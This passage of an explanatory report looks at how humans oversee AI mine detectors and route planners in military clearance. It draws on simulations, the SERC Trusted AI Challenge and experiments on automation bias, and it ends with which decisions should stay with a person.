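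In a team, the AI might always assess woodland and the engineer always assess grass, so neither could handle this fork alone. They can set this division of work in advance or change it as they go.

Oversight and delegation differ mainly in who has to spot the problem. With a veto, the engineer has to see that the wood is a bad choice. With delegation, she sees the picture only if the AI's confidence falls below the threshold, so she never sees the cases where it is confidently wrong. Which is more dangerous can't be determined from the classification alone, because it depends on how often the engineer and the AI are wrong, how long each takes and how well confidence tracks accuracy. Singh and Szajnfarber built simulations to explore this.

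### The first simulation

Singh and Szajnfarber's *Understanding the Tradeoffs of Human-AI System Architecting* simulates a ground vehicle crossing a small map with six points between the start and the end. The links between the points cross woods, grass, and sandy or rocky ground. At each point, a drone scans every link ahead, taking 1 minute per link. An AI or a human expert then labels each link clear or not clear and gives a confidence for each label. The AI takes 1 minute per link and the human takes 30, but the AI's accuracy varies much more. The system ranks the links and chooses one, and the vehicle guides the troops along it in 20 minutes. If the link has a mine, clearing it takes another 40 minutes.

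The approver takes 5 minutes to decide whether the AI's confidence is high enough. If it is 50% or lower, she orders a new reading.

| Arrangement | Mean time | Mean mines hit |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75.6 min | 0.26 |
| AI with a human approver | 101.8 min | 0 |
| Humans alone | 212 min | 0 |

Singh and Szajnfarber also report that the AI alone avoided every mine in 80% of runs, hit one in 18.4% and hit two in 1.6%. This averages 0.216 mines a run, but their table gives 0.26. The table's mean time of 75.6 minutes is consistent with 0.216, since runs in which the AI hit no mines took 67 minutes and 67 + (0.216 × 40) = 75.6. The 0.26 is probably a typing error.

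Singh and Szajnfarber give the time for humans alone as 137 minutes in one place and 212 in another. The 212 figure fits their stated timings. The AI took 67 minutes on its route, and the total rises to 212 if an expert reads five links on that route at 30 minutes each instead of 1. At 15 minutes each, the total would be 137, but they mention no 15-minute reading, so this explanation of the lower figure is a guess. The three arrangements rank in the same order with either figure.

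The approver added about 26 minutes to the AI's mean time and avoided 0.216 mines a run, or about two hours for each mine avoided. Under the formula from the previous section, a planner would include the approver if w were above roughly 121 minutes, on top of the 40 minutes that the simulation already adds for a mine. Two hours is a short delay if each mine avoided prevents a death, unless the platoon is waiting under fire. Humans alone added about ten and a half hours for each mine avoided and did no better than the approver at avoiding mines.

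The two zeros call for caution. The shares of runs are consistent with as few as 125 runs, and a record of no mines in 125 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. The approver's rule also depends only on the AI's stated confidence, so she can stop every missed mine only if the AI reports low confidence each time it is about to miss one, which is not guaranteed with real detectors.

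### Coded humans in the 2025 testbed

In *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) extended the comparison to more of the categories in the classification. The task resembles the Canadian Traveller Problem in mathematics, in which a traveller has a map but finds out that a road is blocked only on reaching it. In this version, the drone gives some warning, and the vehicle can remove a mine but can't turn back.

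No people took part. Each human was a set of rules, some of which imitate psychology:

| Arrangement | Rule for reading a road |
|---|---|
| Approver | Accepts the AI's label if its confidence is above a threshold. The threshold drops after each correct AI decision and rises by 20% after a mine |
| AI delegates to human | The AI passes on every reading below a fixed confidence threshold |
| Human delegates to AI | The human grows more suspicious with each "clear" in a row and can hand over. A mine or an unclear road resets the suspicion |
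| AI checks human | The AI overrides the human if they disagree and it is at least 10% more confident |
| Team | Terrain determines who reads, on the basis of past performance |

The approver's rule makes her steadily more lenient over a long run of correct readings, so she checks least just before the AI's first mistake.

The rules for choosing a road are easiest to follow at the fork. When the AI chooses alone, it takes the road with the lowest expected time. Singh and Szajnfarber give the formula in a later paper in INCOSE's *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), an issue of the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering. It simplifies to

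expected time = driving time + clearing time × (1 − confidence that the road is clear)

In that paper, clearing a mine takes 60 minutes. The expected time is 20 + 60 × 0.35 = 41 minutes through the wood and 28 + 60 × 0.25 = 43 minutes across the grass. The AI chooses the wood, which saves an expected two minutes but has a 35% chance of a mine instead of 25%.

Most of the human rules from 2025 would allow or produce the opposite choice. A human with a veto may reject the AI's road if the AI reads the terrain on the next quickest road more reliably, as it does with grass in this case. If two roads are within 10 minutes of each other, a delegating AI leaves the decision to a human, who takes the highest-confidence road that still leads towards the destination. An approver who reviews the whole route before departure may swap it for one over better terrain if the trip takes no more than 15% longer.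 Executive command has a conservative setting, which favours roads that the AI can read confidently, and an aggressive one, which favours progress.

These simulated humans are prudent because Singh and Szajnfarber programmed them that way. A real engineer with a veto might be distracted by another screen. The testbed can show what would happen if people behaved as assumed in the rules, but only studies of real people can establish whether they do.

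Singh and Szajnfarber varied the map size, terrain, mine density and confidence of both readers. They measured travel time, path length, mines hit, missed mines and false alarms. The arrangement, the environment and the combination of the two all had statistically significant effects. Enlarging the map while keeping mine density and confidence the same greatly changed how some arrangements performed relative to others.

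They also found that mixed systems do not always fall between AI alone and humans alone. The first simulation's timings show how this can happen. A link that the approver sends to an expert takes 36 minutes to read: 1 for the AI, 5 for the approver's decision and 30 for the expert. An expert working without the AI takes 30 minutes. On ground where the AI's confidence is nearly always low, an AI with a human approver would therefore be slower than experts alone.

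### Tired readers and unfamiliar ground

The INCOSE paper provides the fullest results. Singh and Szajnfarber tested 21 arrangements, combining seven ways of reading a road with three ways of choosing one (AI, human selector and executive command). They used 5,000 runs for each environment. Few earlier studies had compared arrangements directly. One that they cite, Alina Griner's 2012 MIT thesis on drone routes, found that editing an algorithm's finished route worked better than giving the algorithm general areas to pass through.

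The simulated readers are much weaker than the ones in the first simulation, where humans never hit a mine:

| Terrain | AI accuracy | Human accuracy | Who reads in a team | Pairs that differ in time | Pairs that differ in mines hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooded | 55–75% | 65–75% | AI | 24.8% | 18.1% |
| Grassy | 65–75% | 75–85% | Human | 64.3% | 33.8% |
| Swampy | 60–70% | 65–70% | AI | 65.2% | 12.4% |
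| Sandy | 80–85% | 70–80% | AI | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Rocky | 55–75% | 70–85% | Human | 64.3% | 43.8% |

A mixed team can be more accurate than either the human or the AI alone because each reads a different terrain better. On a map that is half grass and half sand, with each reader's accuracy at the middle of its range, the AI alone would be right about 76% of the time and the human alone about 78%. A team that gives the grass to the human and the sand to the AI would be right about 81% of the time. On a map with only sand, the AI would do all the reading, so the team would be no more accurate than the AI alone. Singh and Szajnfarber found that the teams' advantage disappeared when they moved them from mixed maps to maps with a single terrain.

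The team's rule isn't based only on accuracy, though. The team assigns woods and swamps to the AI, even though the human range there is at least as good. The AI is much quicker in both, but that is a benefit only if the time saved is worth the extra mines.

The last two columns compare how strongly the arrangements reacted to a change of terrain. For each of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 arrangements, Singh and Szajnfarber tested whether switching from mixed terrain to a single terrain changed one arrangement's results more than the other's. With a switch to sand, 76.7% of the pairs differed in how much their travel time changed, and 69.5% in how much the number of mines hit changed. With a switch to woods, the figures were 24.8% and 18.1%, so the arrangements reacted more alike to woods than to sand.

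Terrain had a large effect on some arrangements. Between an arrangement's best and worst terrain, mean crossing time differed by 232 to 954 minutes, and the mean number of mines by 1.0 to 1.8. Humans alone and the human who delegates to the AI were among the least affected. The AI that delegates to a human and the approver were among the most affected. Arrangements that varied less with terrain did not necessarily perform better, since humans alone were not the fastest or the safest everywhere.

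A separate experiment enlarged the maps from 5 by 5 points to 15 by 15 and added human fatigue. With each decision, the bottom of the human's accuracy range dropped by 0.3 percentage points and the top by 0.2, up to a limit. The human also became more willing to accept the AI's labels or hand work over. After 50 decisions on grass, a range of 75–85% would have fallen to 60–75%, a little worse than the AI's.

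As the maps grew, the risk of hitting mines rose most noticeably for humans alone and for the approver. The AI's risk stayed steady, since it doesn't tire. The risk rose less for teams, because the human read only some of the roads.

The approver did very well in the first simulation but was fragile in both of these tests, probably because it depends on both the AI and the person. It starts from the AI's label, so it does worse on terrain that the AI labels badly, and it relies on a person who accepts more labels as she tires. This is probably the most useful result in the paper, because many people have the approver in mind when they ask for a human in the loop. However, the result comes from a model in which Singh and Szajnfarber chose the rate of fatigue, and they write that loss of vigilance is not guaranteed in practice.

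In other respects, the model favours human oversight. Both readers' confidence exactly matches their accuracy, whereas real AI systems are often confidently wrong. Tired humans make more errors but never slow down, and a human is always available. Singh and Szajnfarber compare this constant availability with the remote staff who help Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo has fewer of these staff than cars, which usually works, but a power cut in San Francisco stalled many cars at once. An engineer who watches five lanes could have the same problem if fog made the AI refer all five to her at once.

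The "risk" in these results is also only a risk of delay, because nobody dies in the simulations. A mine delays the vehicle by an hour, and the AI's formula counts it that way when choosing a road. This is reasonable for a robot that can dig the mine up, but using the same formula to route a platoon on foot would mean counting a soldier's death as an hour's delay.

### Operation Safe Passage

The testbed grew out of the Trusted AI Challenge, a student competition sponsored by the US Army's DEVCOM Armaments Center and the Pentagon's research and engineering office. The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university research network that works for the Pentagon, organised the competition and describes it in its *Research Highlight* (2025). SERC selected seven teams, from the University of Virginia, Virginia Tech, Purdue, George Washington, Arizona, the Stevens Institute of Technology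 and Old Dominion. The teams had to get troops through a simulated minefield with a drone, a mine-clearing ground vehicle, an AI detector and a human expert.

The organisers did not let the teams improve the detector. SERC's *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Systems Engineering Challenge* (2024) explains that the aim was to get trustworthy behaviour from "components that are less trustworthy". An army that buys a detector is often in this position, because it may be able to change who checks the output but not the model.

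In the first round, in summer 2024, the teams worked on concepts. In the second, that autumn, they built prototypes in a shared simulator. The third, in spring 2025, added more agents, harsher conditions and the possibility of death.

*Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Armaments Systems Engineering* (Beling, 2024) reports that the data on how well the AI and the expert found mines came from four test events, one in the morning and one at night at each of two locations. It is less clear how closely the figures used in each round reflected real tests. In their INCOSE article on the competition, Saliba, Meno and colleagues call the first-round figures placeholders. Those figures put the AI's accuracy between 56% and 96% across a grid of 100 squares. Beling told the teams that the updated simulator's estimates reflected the test data. The updated simulator also placed some mines in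 lines with gaps for safe passage, following an Army field manual, and scattered others at random.

In the early rounds the ground vehicle found and cleared every mine it met, so a reading error caused delay but did not endanger the soldiers behind. In *Trusted AI SE*, Cornejo, Salado and colleagues on the Arizona team noted that this safety depended on where the soldiers were, and asked whether they should wait for the whole path to be clear, walk with the vehicle or follow at a distance. They also considered an enemy who jams the network or inserts false messages, such as a report that a mined stretch is clear. A human approver would be little help if such a message reached the soldiers without passing through her. Arizona dropped out before the final round, which was the first in which a missed mine could kill.

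The Virginia team, one of the best performers, steered the drones and the ground vehicle using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The team added two measures of trust so that people could see what the program was doing. The accuracy avoidance ratio is the share of the vehicle's moves that enter squares where the detector is right less than half the time, so lower is better. Surrounding scan confidence is the average predicted accuracy in the squares scanned around the vehicle.

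The second measure would help the platoon leader in the earlier example, whose map didn't show how well the AI could search each patch of ground. The first measure is weaker because a square with 56% accuracy passes, although the detector there is barely better than chance. No square in the first-round table was below 56%, so on those figures every possible route would have had a perfect score. Both measures show only whether the vehicle stayed where the detector works well, and neither counts mines.

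Purdue's program chose between the AI and the human by trying each arrangement, recording the results and gradually favouring those that did better. It came to favour the human on rocky and swampy ground and the AI on sand and in woods. Singh and Szajnfarber's teams had the same split, except that they gave swamp to the AI. Because the two models differ, a unit that wanted a simple rule for who reads which terrain would have to measure how well its own detector and engineers perform.

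Stevens ran thousands of random scenarios and found that its AI-supported system was more efficient than human readers alone. It also logged the AI's decisions so that people could review them after a mission. These logs partly address Gasser's complaint about missing audit trails, since investigators would know what the AI reported, though perhaps not why it missed a mine. Old Dominion displayed the AI's confidence together with the terrain before the vehicle acted. Virginia Tech added trust requirements and checks with human users to a standard development plan that pairs each design step with a later test.

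Seven judges rated their agreement with twelve statements about each design, covering matters such as staff skills, novelty, risk monitoring and how well the design adapted to damage or lethality. No statement was simply about how many soldiers got across alive, so the final ranking does not show which designs gave the safest crossings. The judges also had different priorities. Those from government cared most about explainability, oversight and reducing risk, those from academia about innovation and rigour, and those from industry about whether a design was practical and could scale up. Meno and Saliba (2025), in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence Challenge for Systems Engineering*, report that the final scores used only the sponsor and industry judges' ratings, to remove academic bias. This probably favoured designs that looked ready to use over those with the strongest evidence.

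SERC wanted lethality in the exercise because danger may change how real people treat a machine's advice. The INCOSE account of the last round describes the teams' methods but gives no casualty figures for the different arrangements. Saliba has named evaluation with real operators as a next step.

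## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

A human approver protects the platoon only if she notices when the AI is wrong. In the simulated minefields, the programmers' rules determined how often she noticed. Researchers have given faulty advice to real people, usually in games or questionnaires with imaginary danger, and have found two opposite failures. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. The other is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it better than one's own judgement.

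Automation bias can lead to an error of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, or an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. When the machine misses a mine, the result is usually an error of omission, because the strip has no red marks and nobody looks at it again. Most of the experiments measure errors of commission.

### A robot that trades time against injury

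Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, had 54 students play a soldier searching a town for gunmen. Before the soldier entered each of 40 sites, a drone reported the chance that a gunman was inside. A robot adviser then recommended either sending in an armoured robot first or going straight in. The armoured robot took about 15 seconds to deploy, and a player who met a gunman without it lost 5 points of health. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, add that players had 25 minutes and that 23 of the sites held gunmen. Using the armoured robot at every site would have taken about 10 of the 25 minutes.

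The adviser weighs health against time, much as the routing formula weighs casualties against minutes. In a simulation that Bhat and colleagues ran before testing real players, an injury and a deployment each cost 10 points, which the program multiplies by a weight for health (w_h) or for time (w_c). The two weights add up to 1. If the effect on future trust is left out, the armoured robot is worth the delay when

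chance of a gunman > w_c / w_h

A cautious player with w_h = 0.8 would want the armoured robot whenever the chance of a gunman is above 25%. An adviser with w_h = 0.5 would never recommend it, because the chance would have to exceed 100%. At a site with a 60% chance of a gunman, the two disagree even though they have the same information and both have done the arithmetic correctly.

Each student played three missions with three versions of the adviser. The first version assumed that the player shared its weighting. The second learned the player's weighting but still used its own to give advice, and the third used the player's. In the first experiment, with 30 students, all versions started from a weighting that Bhat and Shi had estimated from earlier players. This weighting suited the new players well, so adapting it made no significant difference to trust. Players followed 35 or 36 of the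 40 recommendations on average.

In the second experiment, with 24 students, the adviser started without that estimate. Players reported their trust on a slider after each site. Trust averaged 0.42 out of 1 for the version that assumed the player shared its weighting and 0.65 for the one that adapted to the player's. Players followed 28 recommendations from the first and 36 from the second. A third version, which learned the player's weighting but didn't act on it, scored only slightly higher on trust than the first, at 0.45.

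Players also felt they did better with the adaptive adviser, but their scores for health and time did not differ significantly between versions. Bhat and colleagues think this is because the drone's estimate usually gave players enough information to decide for themselves. When the adviser recommended risks they disliked, players could see the threat level and reject the advice. A platoon leader who sees only a finished route would find it much harder to judge when to overrule the system.

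The result also shows why agreement is a poor measure of safety. Players agreed more with the adaptive adviser because it recommended what they already wanted to do. If a commander underestimates the danger of mines, software that adapts to him will probably earn his trust without making his soldiers any safer.

### A guide that had already failed

An older experiment suggests that people are less willing to overrule a robot in an emergency. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) tested people in a real building with artificial smoke and fire alarms. TechRadar's *In an emergency, humans are too trusting of robots* reports that the 42 volunteers, mostly college students, first had to follow a robot to a conference room. The robot proved unreliable, and the researchers told some volunteers that it had broken down. Volunteers still followed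 its instructions during the mock fire, "no matter how well it had performed previously", one of the researchers told CBS News.

The researchers believed that the volunteers saw the robot as an authority figure and relied on it more because a fire is stressful. In simulations without an emergency, people were less likely to trust a faulty robot. This fits the behaviour of the students in the reconnaissance game, who calmly rejected 12 of the 40 recommendations when the adviser's weighting did not suit them. But the students also had a threat estimate on the screen, so the difference may be due to information as well as stress. Some volunteers in the mock fire may have suspected a test and assumed that following the robot was part of it. The experiment is ten years old, and people who now use AI every day may be less impressed by a robot.

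### Nine thousand people and an unfamiliar aircraft

In the largest experiment on military identification, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 members of the public to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The participants were adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their own.

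Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score, and found that how often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on that score. Their model puts the chance of a change at 20% for people with the lowest score, 16% for those with the highest, and a peak of 25% at a score in between. They interpret this pattern as a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. If they are right, a one-day AI course could make a soldier more inclined to defer to the machine.

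However, the advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. The share of changes that were improvements is a better measure. Among people who had done badly during practice, that share rose from about 50% for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. The figure for the most experienced is based on few people, because three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on an AI-background scale that ran to about 0.9.

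Skill at the task mattered too. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right.

### West Point cadets on the same task

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison in the table covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's features against a guide.

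| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not take right AI advice, as a share of these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it. In their model, being a cadet significantly predicted who followed wrong advice, but AI background, trust in AI and practice performance did not, which gives little support to the AI part of their explanation. Other differences between the groups may have contributed. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot, and came from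 nine countries. The cadets were volunteers who received a small amount of course credit, and 55% of those invited did not complete the survey.

The experiment also tested a simple confidence signal. Participants read either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that testing was still under way. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often after the reassuring description, while the young members of the public barely reacted to it. (The paper's text and tables give different overall rates of changed answers, so this ratio is safer to rely on than the percentages.)

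Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as good calibration, meaning that their trust matched the evidence of reliability. Relying on the label is sensible if it is informative, but in the experiment it was unrelated to accuracy, because the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions. Relying on the label could also hurt the cadets if a mine detector passed extensive tests on one kind of terrain and was then used on another, because the label would still be true even though the detector might be less accurate there.

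### When no evidence is left to check

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) made it almost impossible for participants to check the machine's advice. In their first experiment, 135 people carried out simulated drone strikes. In each trial, they saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanlike robot, which had warned them that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

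When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, it would have fallen to about 46%, so they kept some ability to tell good advice from bad. Initial confidence was 66 out of 100 among those who kept their answers, compared with 49 among those who reversed them.

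Participants had unlimited time to think, so haste does not explain the result. A lack of evidence probably explains it, at least in part. A participant who doubted her memory could look only at an unmarked picture, and the robot seemed intelligent. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and far fewer of them followed bad advice. The gap between 58.3% and 8.3% exaggerates the difference, because Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, while the cadets' figure appears to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI made the same mistake.

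The imaginary victims here were civilians, but an engineer who has only the AI's own drone images to go on can be in a similar position to the participants. More time with the same images will not help her much.

### Advice about whose lives to risk

Advice can also change how people value lives. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser in a command-and-control simulation for three months. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for 21. The cadets then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

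The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which in this dilemma meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets, or 48%, changed their choice, and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was a robot or a human. The same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of the 30 changed again. About half of the 30 ended with their original choice.

The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so these changes are not errors the way misreading an aircraft is. But they suggest that the software a commander consults may influence how much risk he considers acceptable. If planning software has a default weight for casualties and presents its route as the recommended one, some commanders will probably move towards that weight without noticing that they have made a choice about soldiers' lives.

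### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In 2003, the Patriot air-defence system shot down friendly aircraft, including a Royal Air Force Tornado, in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn, whose sources include a 2004 British Ministry of Defence accident summary, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and its Identification Friend or Foe equipment, which helps to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid and got worse because it was established practice for units to rely on the automated settings by default.

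The airmen were in much the same position as the platoon in the lane, since their lives depended on how their own side's equipment classified them. The operators had reason to act quickly, because a crew that waits to check a real incoming missile may be killed by it. If the tracking and identification equipment were both giving wrong information, comparing them would not have been a reliable check.

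The default settings make it hard to blame only the operators' psychology. As Kahn and colleagues point out, when an organisation writes procedures that require personnel to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault. A Patriot operator trained to resist automation bias would still have been working in a unit that treated the automatic setting as normal.

### Good advice ignored

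For the cadets, the table above gives 44.4% for right advice not taken and 3.9% for wrong advice followed. Most of that difference probably comes from how Kahn and colleagues counted. The advice was right in about half the rounds, so 44.4% of all rounds is nearly nine in ten of the rounds with right advice. Cadets who had correctly identified 77% of the aircraft in practice cannot have needed correcting that often. The figure seems to include cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

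Some people do reject good advice, though. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, a US warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to their second-hand account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Horowitz and Kahn also cite a 2014 paper by Alvarado-Valencia and Barrero, which found that people trust a normally reliable system less after they have seen it fail. The volunteers in the mock fire did the opposite, so a single failure does not always reduce trust.

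In mine detection, frequent false alarms are a more likely cause of distrust. Suppose the hypothetical detector from earlier, which flags 95% of mined segments and 10% of empty ones, is used on a field where 10 of 1,000 segments are mined. It will flag 9 or 10 mined segments and about 99 empty ones, so an engineer who checks every flagged segment will find nothing about nine times in ten. After a day of this, she may well start to ignore the flags or switch off the alarm.

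Yet a marked segment in this field is almost nine times as likely to hold a mine as a segment picked at random. If she ignores the marks, the platoon loses nearly all the benefit of the detector, even though the detector's own miss rate is unchanged. The choice of threshold therefore also depends on how many false alarms the engineers will tolerate.

A cautious system can lose trust even when its user is equally cautious. In the simulation by Bhat and colleagues, a programmed user judged each recommendation by what happened at the site. When the user took the armoured robot into an empty building, the delay counted against the recommendation, although the precaution had been reasonable given the threat estimate. Soldiers who take a long detour and never learn whether the shorter route was mined could easily conclude that the detour was a waste of time.

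### When a human check helps

A check works best when the person can compare the advice with her own evidence. The reconnaissance players had the drone's threat estimate, and their scores held up even when the adviser's weighting was wrong for them. The cadets could see the aircraft's features and had a guide. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically about the output and verify it independently. For the platoon, this is another reason to give the engineer evidence from outside the AI's images.

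It probably also matters whether people see the AI's advice before or after they make their own judgment. In the aircraft and drone-strike experiments, participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. An engineer whose screen shows the AI's red marks from the start may never form her own view, so these experiments could understate how much she would rely on the AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in medical emergencies, cites earlier research showing that people's acceptance of a recommendation can depend on whether they see it before or after making an initial decision.

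Having the AI explain its recommendations is a less dependable remedy. The same review found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong recommendations in some studies and increased it in others. A plausible reason for calling a strip clear, such as "no disturbed soil", may reassure an engineer without telling her whether the camera could see the soil. In one experiment on nutrition decisions, people learned more when they saw the AI's explanation without a recommendation than when they had no AI support. An equivalent for mine clearance might be a map that shows only how well the ground was searched and lets the engineer decide whether it is clear.

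Long runs of correct output make human checking less effective. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This gives some support to the rule used in the simulated minefields, where the approver became more lenient after each correct reading. A better detector will usually still be safer overall, but an army should not assume that the engineer checking its readings will catch the same share of mistakes as she did when the detector was less accurate.

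There is less evidence on time pressure. In the 9,000-person survey, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds, which had a seven-second limit. Those rounds could also hide a feature of the aircraft completely, so the time limit was not the only difficulty. A time limit in an online survey also does not closely reproduce the pressure of being under shellfire. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report with recommendations for the US Air Force, lists the effect of time pressure on decisions with different kinds of AI as a question that still needs research.

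Training may help if it covers the task as well as the technology. The results from the public suggest that a little knowledge of AI can increase deference to it, while people who were good at identifying aircraft were less easily swayed. CSET recommends that operators train on a system's capabilities and limits, that those involved in lethal operations pass an examination, and that units using such systems be certified regularly. These proposals are reasonable, but CSET presents no trials showing that they reduce errors. An examination for the platoon's engineer could include strips that the AI has wrongly marked as clear, since those are the mistakes she most needs to catch.

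## Which decisions in clearance and routing need a human?

An engineer has time to check only some decisions carefully, so an army has to choose which ones are worth her time. The platoon's night crossing involves eight decisions. A person may contribute facts that the sensors lack, a value judgement (such as how long to delay to avoid a casualty) or the lawful authority to order others to act. Better software can reduce the need for a person to supply facts, but it doesn't replace the value judgement or the authority. The times in the table are rough guesses for this invented mission.

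| Decision | What a person adds | Time available | What automation may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk is the task worth? | Value judgement, authority | Hours | A default replaces a view of the mission |
| Where to set the threshold? | Value judgement | Hours | Nobody weighs misses against detours |
| How to read doubtful images? | Outside facts | Minutes | A separate chance to catch a miss |
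| Which route? | Outside facts, value judgement | Minutes | Dangers missing from the planner's formula |
| Set off a charge? | Knowledge of who is nearby, authority | Minutes, or seconds under fire | A last check before an irreversible act |
| Declare the lane clear? | Responsibility for the claim | Minutes | Somebody who vouches for the remaining risk |
| Commit the troops? | Value judgement, authority | Minutes | A check that the purpose still justifies the danger |
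| Stop or turn back? | Facts on the spot, authority | Seconds | Freedom to depart from the plan |

### Before the platoon moves

The company commander first decides how much risk the crossing is worth. He may accept a 5% chance of a mine in the lane if the platoon is going to relieve a surrounded unit, but he would not accept it for a rehearsal. The detector's estimate is the same in both cases, so he would still have to make this decision with a better detector.

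The threshold looks like a technical setting, but it depends on the same judgement. Suppose the AI's score s is an accurate probability that an object is a mine. Flagging a harmless object costs a five-minute detour, and failing to flag a real mine costs one casualty, which the planner values at w minutes. Flagging the object is better when

s × w > (1 − s) × 5, which means s > 5/(w + 5)

With w at 600 minutes, the threshold should be about 0.8%. A threshold of 50% would be right only if w were 5 minutes, which would make a casualty no worse than one detour. Real scores are often poor estimates of probability, so engineers would need test data to find the equivalent setting. A program can calculate the threshold, but it can't get the value of w from images of the field.

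The imbalance can be just as large at sea. CMRE, NATO's maritime research centre, reports that in 1991 a mine costing a few tens of thousands of dollars put the USS Princeton, a two-year-old, $2 billion warship, out of action.

Interpreting unclear images is mostly a factual task, and navies already divide it between software and people. Baird Maritime's *UK awards £10m contract to Thales for autonomous minehunting centres* describes portable command centres in which AI filters the raw sensor data and operators use the results to detect and classify threats. This saves operators a lot of work, but they may never see a mine that the AI has filtered out.

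Having an engineer check only the doubtful cases can be a good use of her time. In the earlier example, an independent human reading of a 20-segment lane took 80 minutes and cut the chance that a mine remained from 11.6% to 0.7%. Suppose the AI instead refers only the 15% of "clear" segments with the lowest confidence scores, and that these contain 60% of the mines it missed. The engineer would read about three segments per lane in 12 minutes, and the chance would fall to about 5%. This leaves more risk than a full reading because she never sees the other 40% of the missed mines, but it removes about four times as much risk per minute of her time.

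In Singh and Szajnfarber's simulated minefields, a person can influence the choice of route at two moments. In the "strategic" version, she reviews the whole route before departure, when she has time to compare complete routes but the drone has not yet scanned the later roads. In the "tactical" version, she chooses only when a road ahead turns out to be unclear, with fresher information but less time to use it. Software can probably rank routes faster and more consistently than she can in either version, but she may know that the platoon is too tired for the longer track, or that a neighbouring unit plans to shell the wood.

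### In the field

Setting off a charge is easier to divide between machine and operator. Baird Maritime's *UK Royal Navy tests ROV for possible Hormuz minehunting mission* describes an underwater vehicle that can travel to preset coordinates on its own. It nails a firing system to the mine and backs away, unreeling a cable, and the operator then fires a charge that can cut through more than a metre of steel. Human approval adds little delay because the vehicle has to withdraw anyway, and the operator can use that time to check that no diver or boat has come too close. When soldiers breach a minefield under fire, there is less time for this check, and more of them may be near the explosion.

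Declaring a lane clear means estimating the remaining risk and promising that it is low enough. Software can produce the estimate, but the promise is useful only if others have reason to believe it. Gasser asks his readers in humanitarian demining, "Would you walk on land declared safe by an unproven technology", and he is objecting to the lack of proof. A detector with a long, public record on similar ground might eventually deserve more confidence than a tired engineer.

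At sea, shipowners and insurers need the same confidence. Vianello and Giorguli add that by declaring a large hazardous area in the Strait of Hormuz, Iran left its adversaries to show that there was no threat. A navy that calls a channel in such an area clear therefore needs evidence that outsiders will accept, and probably an officer or authority willing to vouch for it.

Committing the troops is a separate decision from declaring the lane clear. By the time the lane is ready, the surrounded unit may have withdrawn, in which case even a 1% risk is too high. If the commander is in radio contact with the unit, he can check this in about a minute, so keeping him in this decision takes much less time than having an engineer reread every image.

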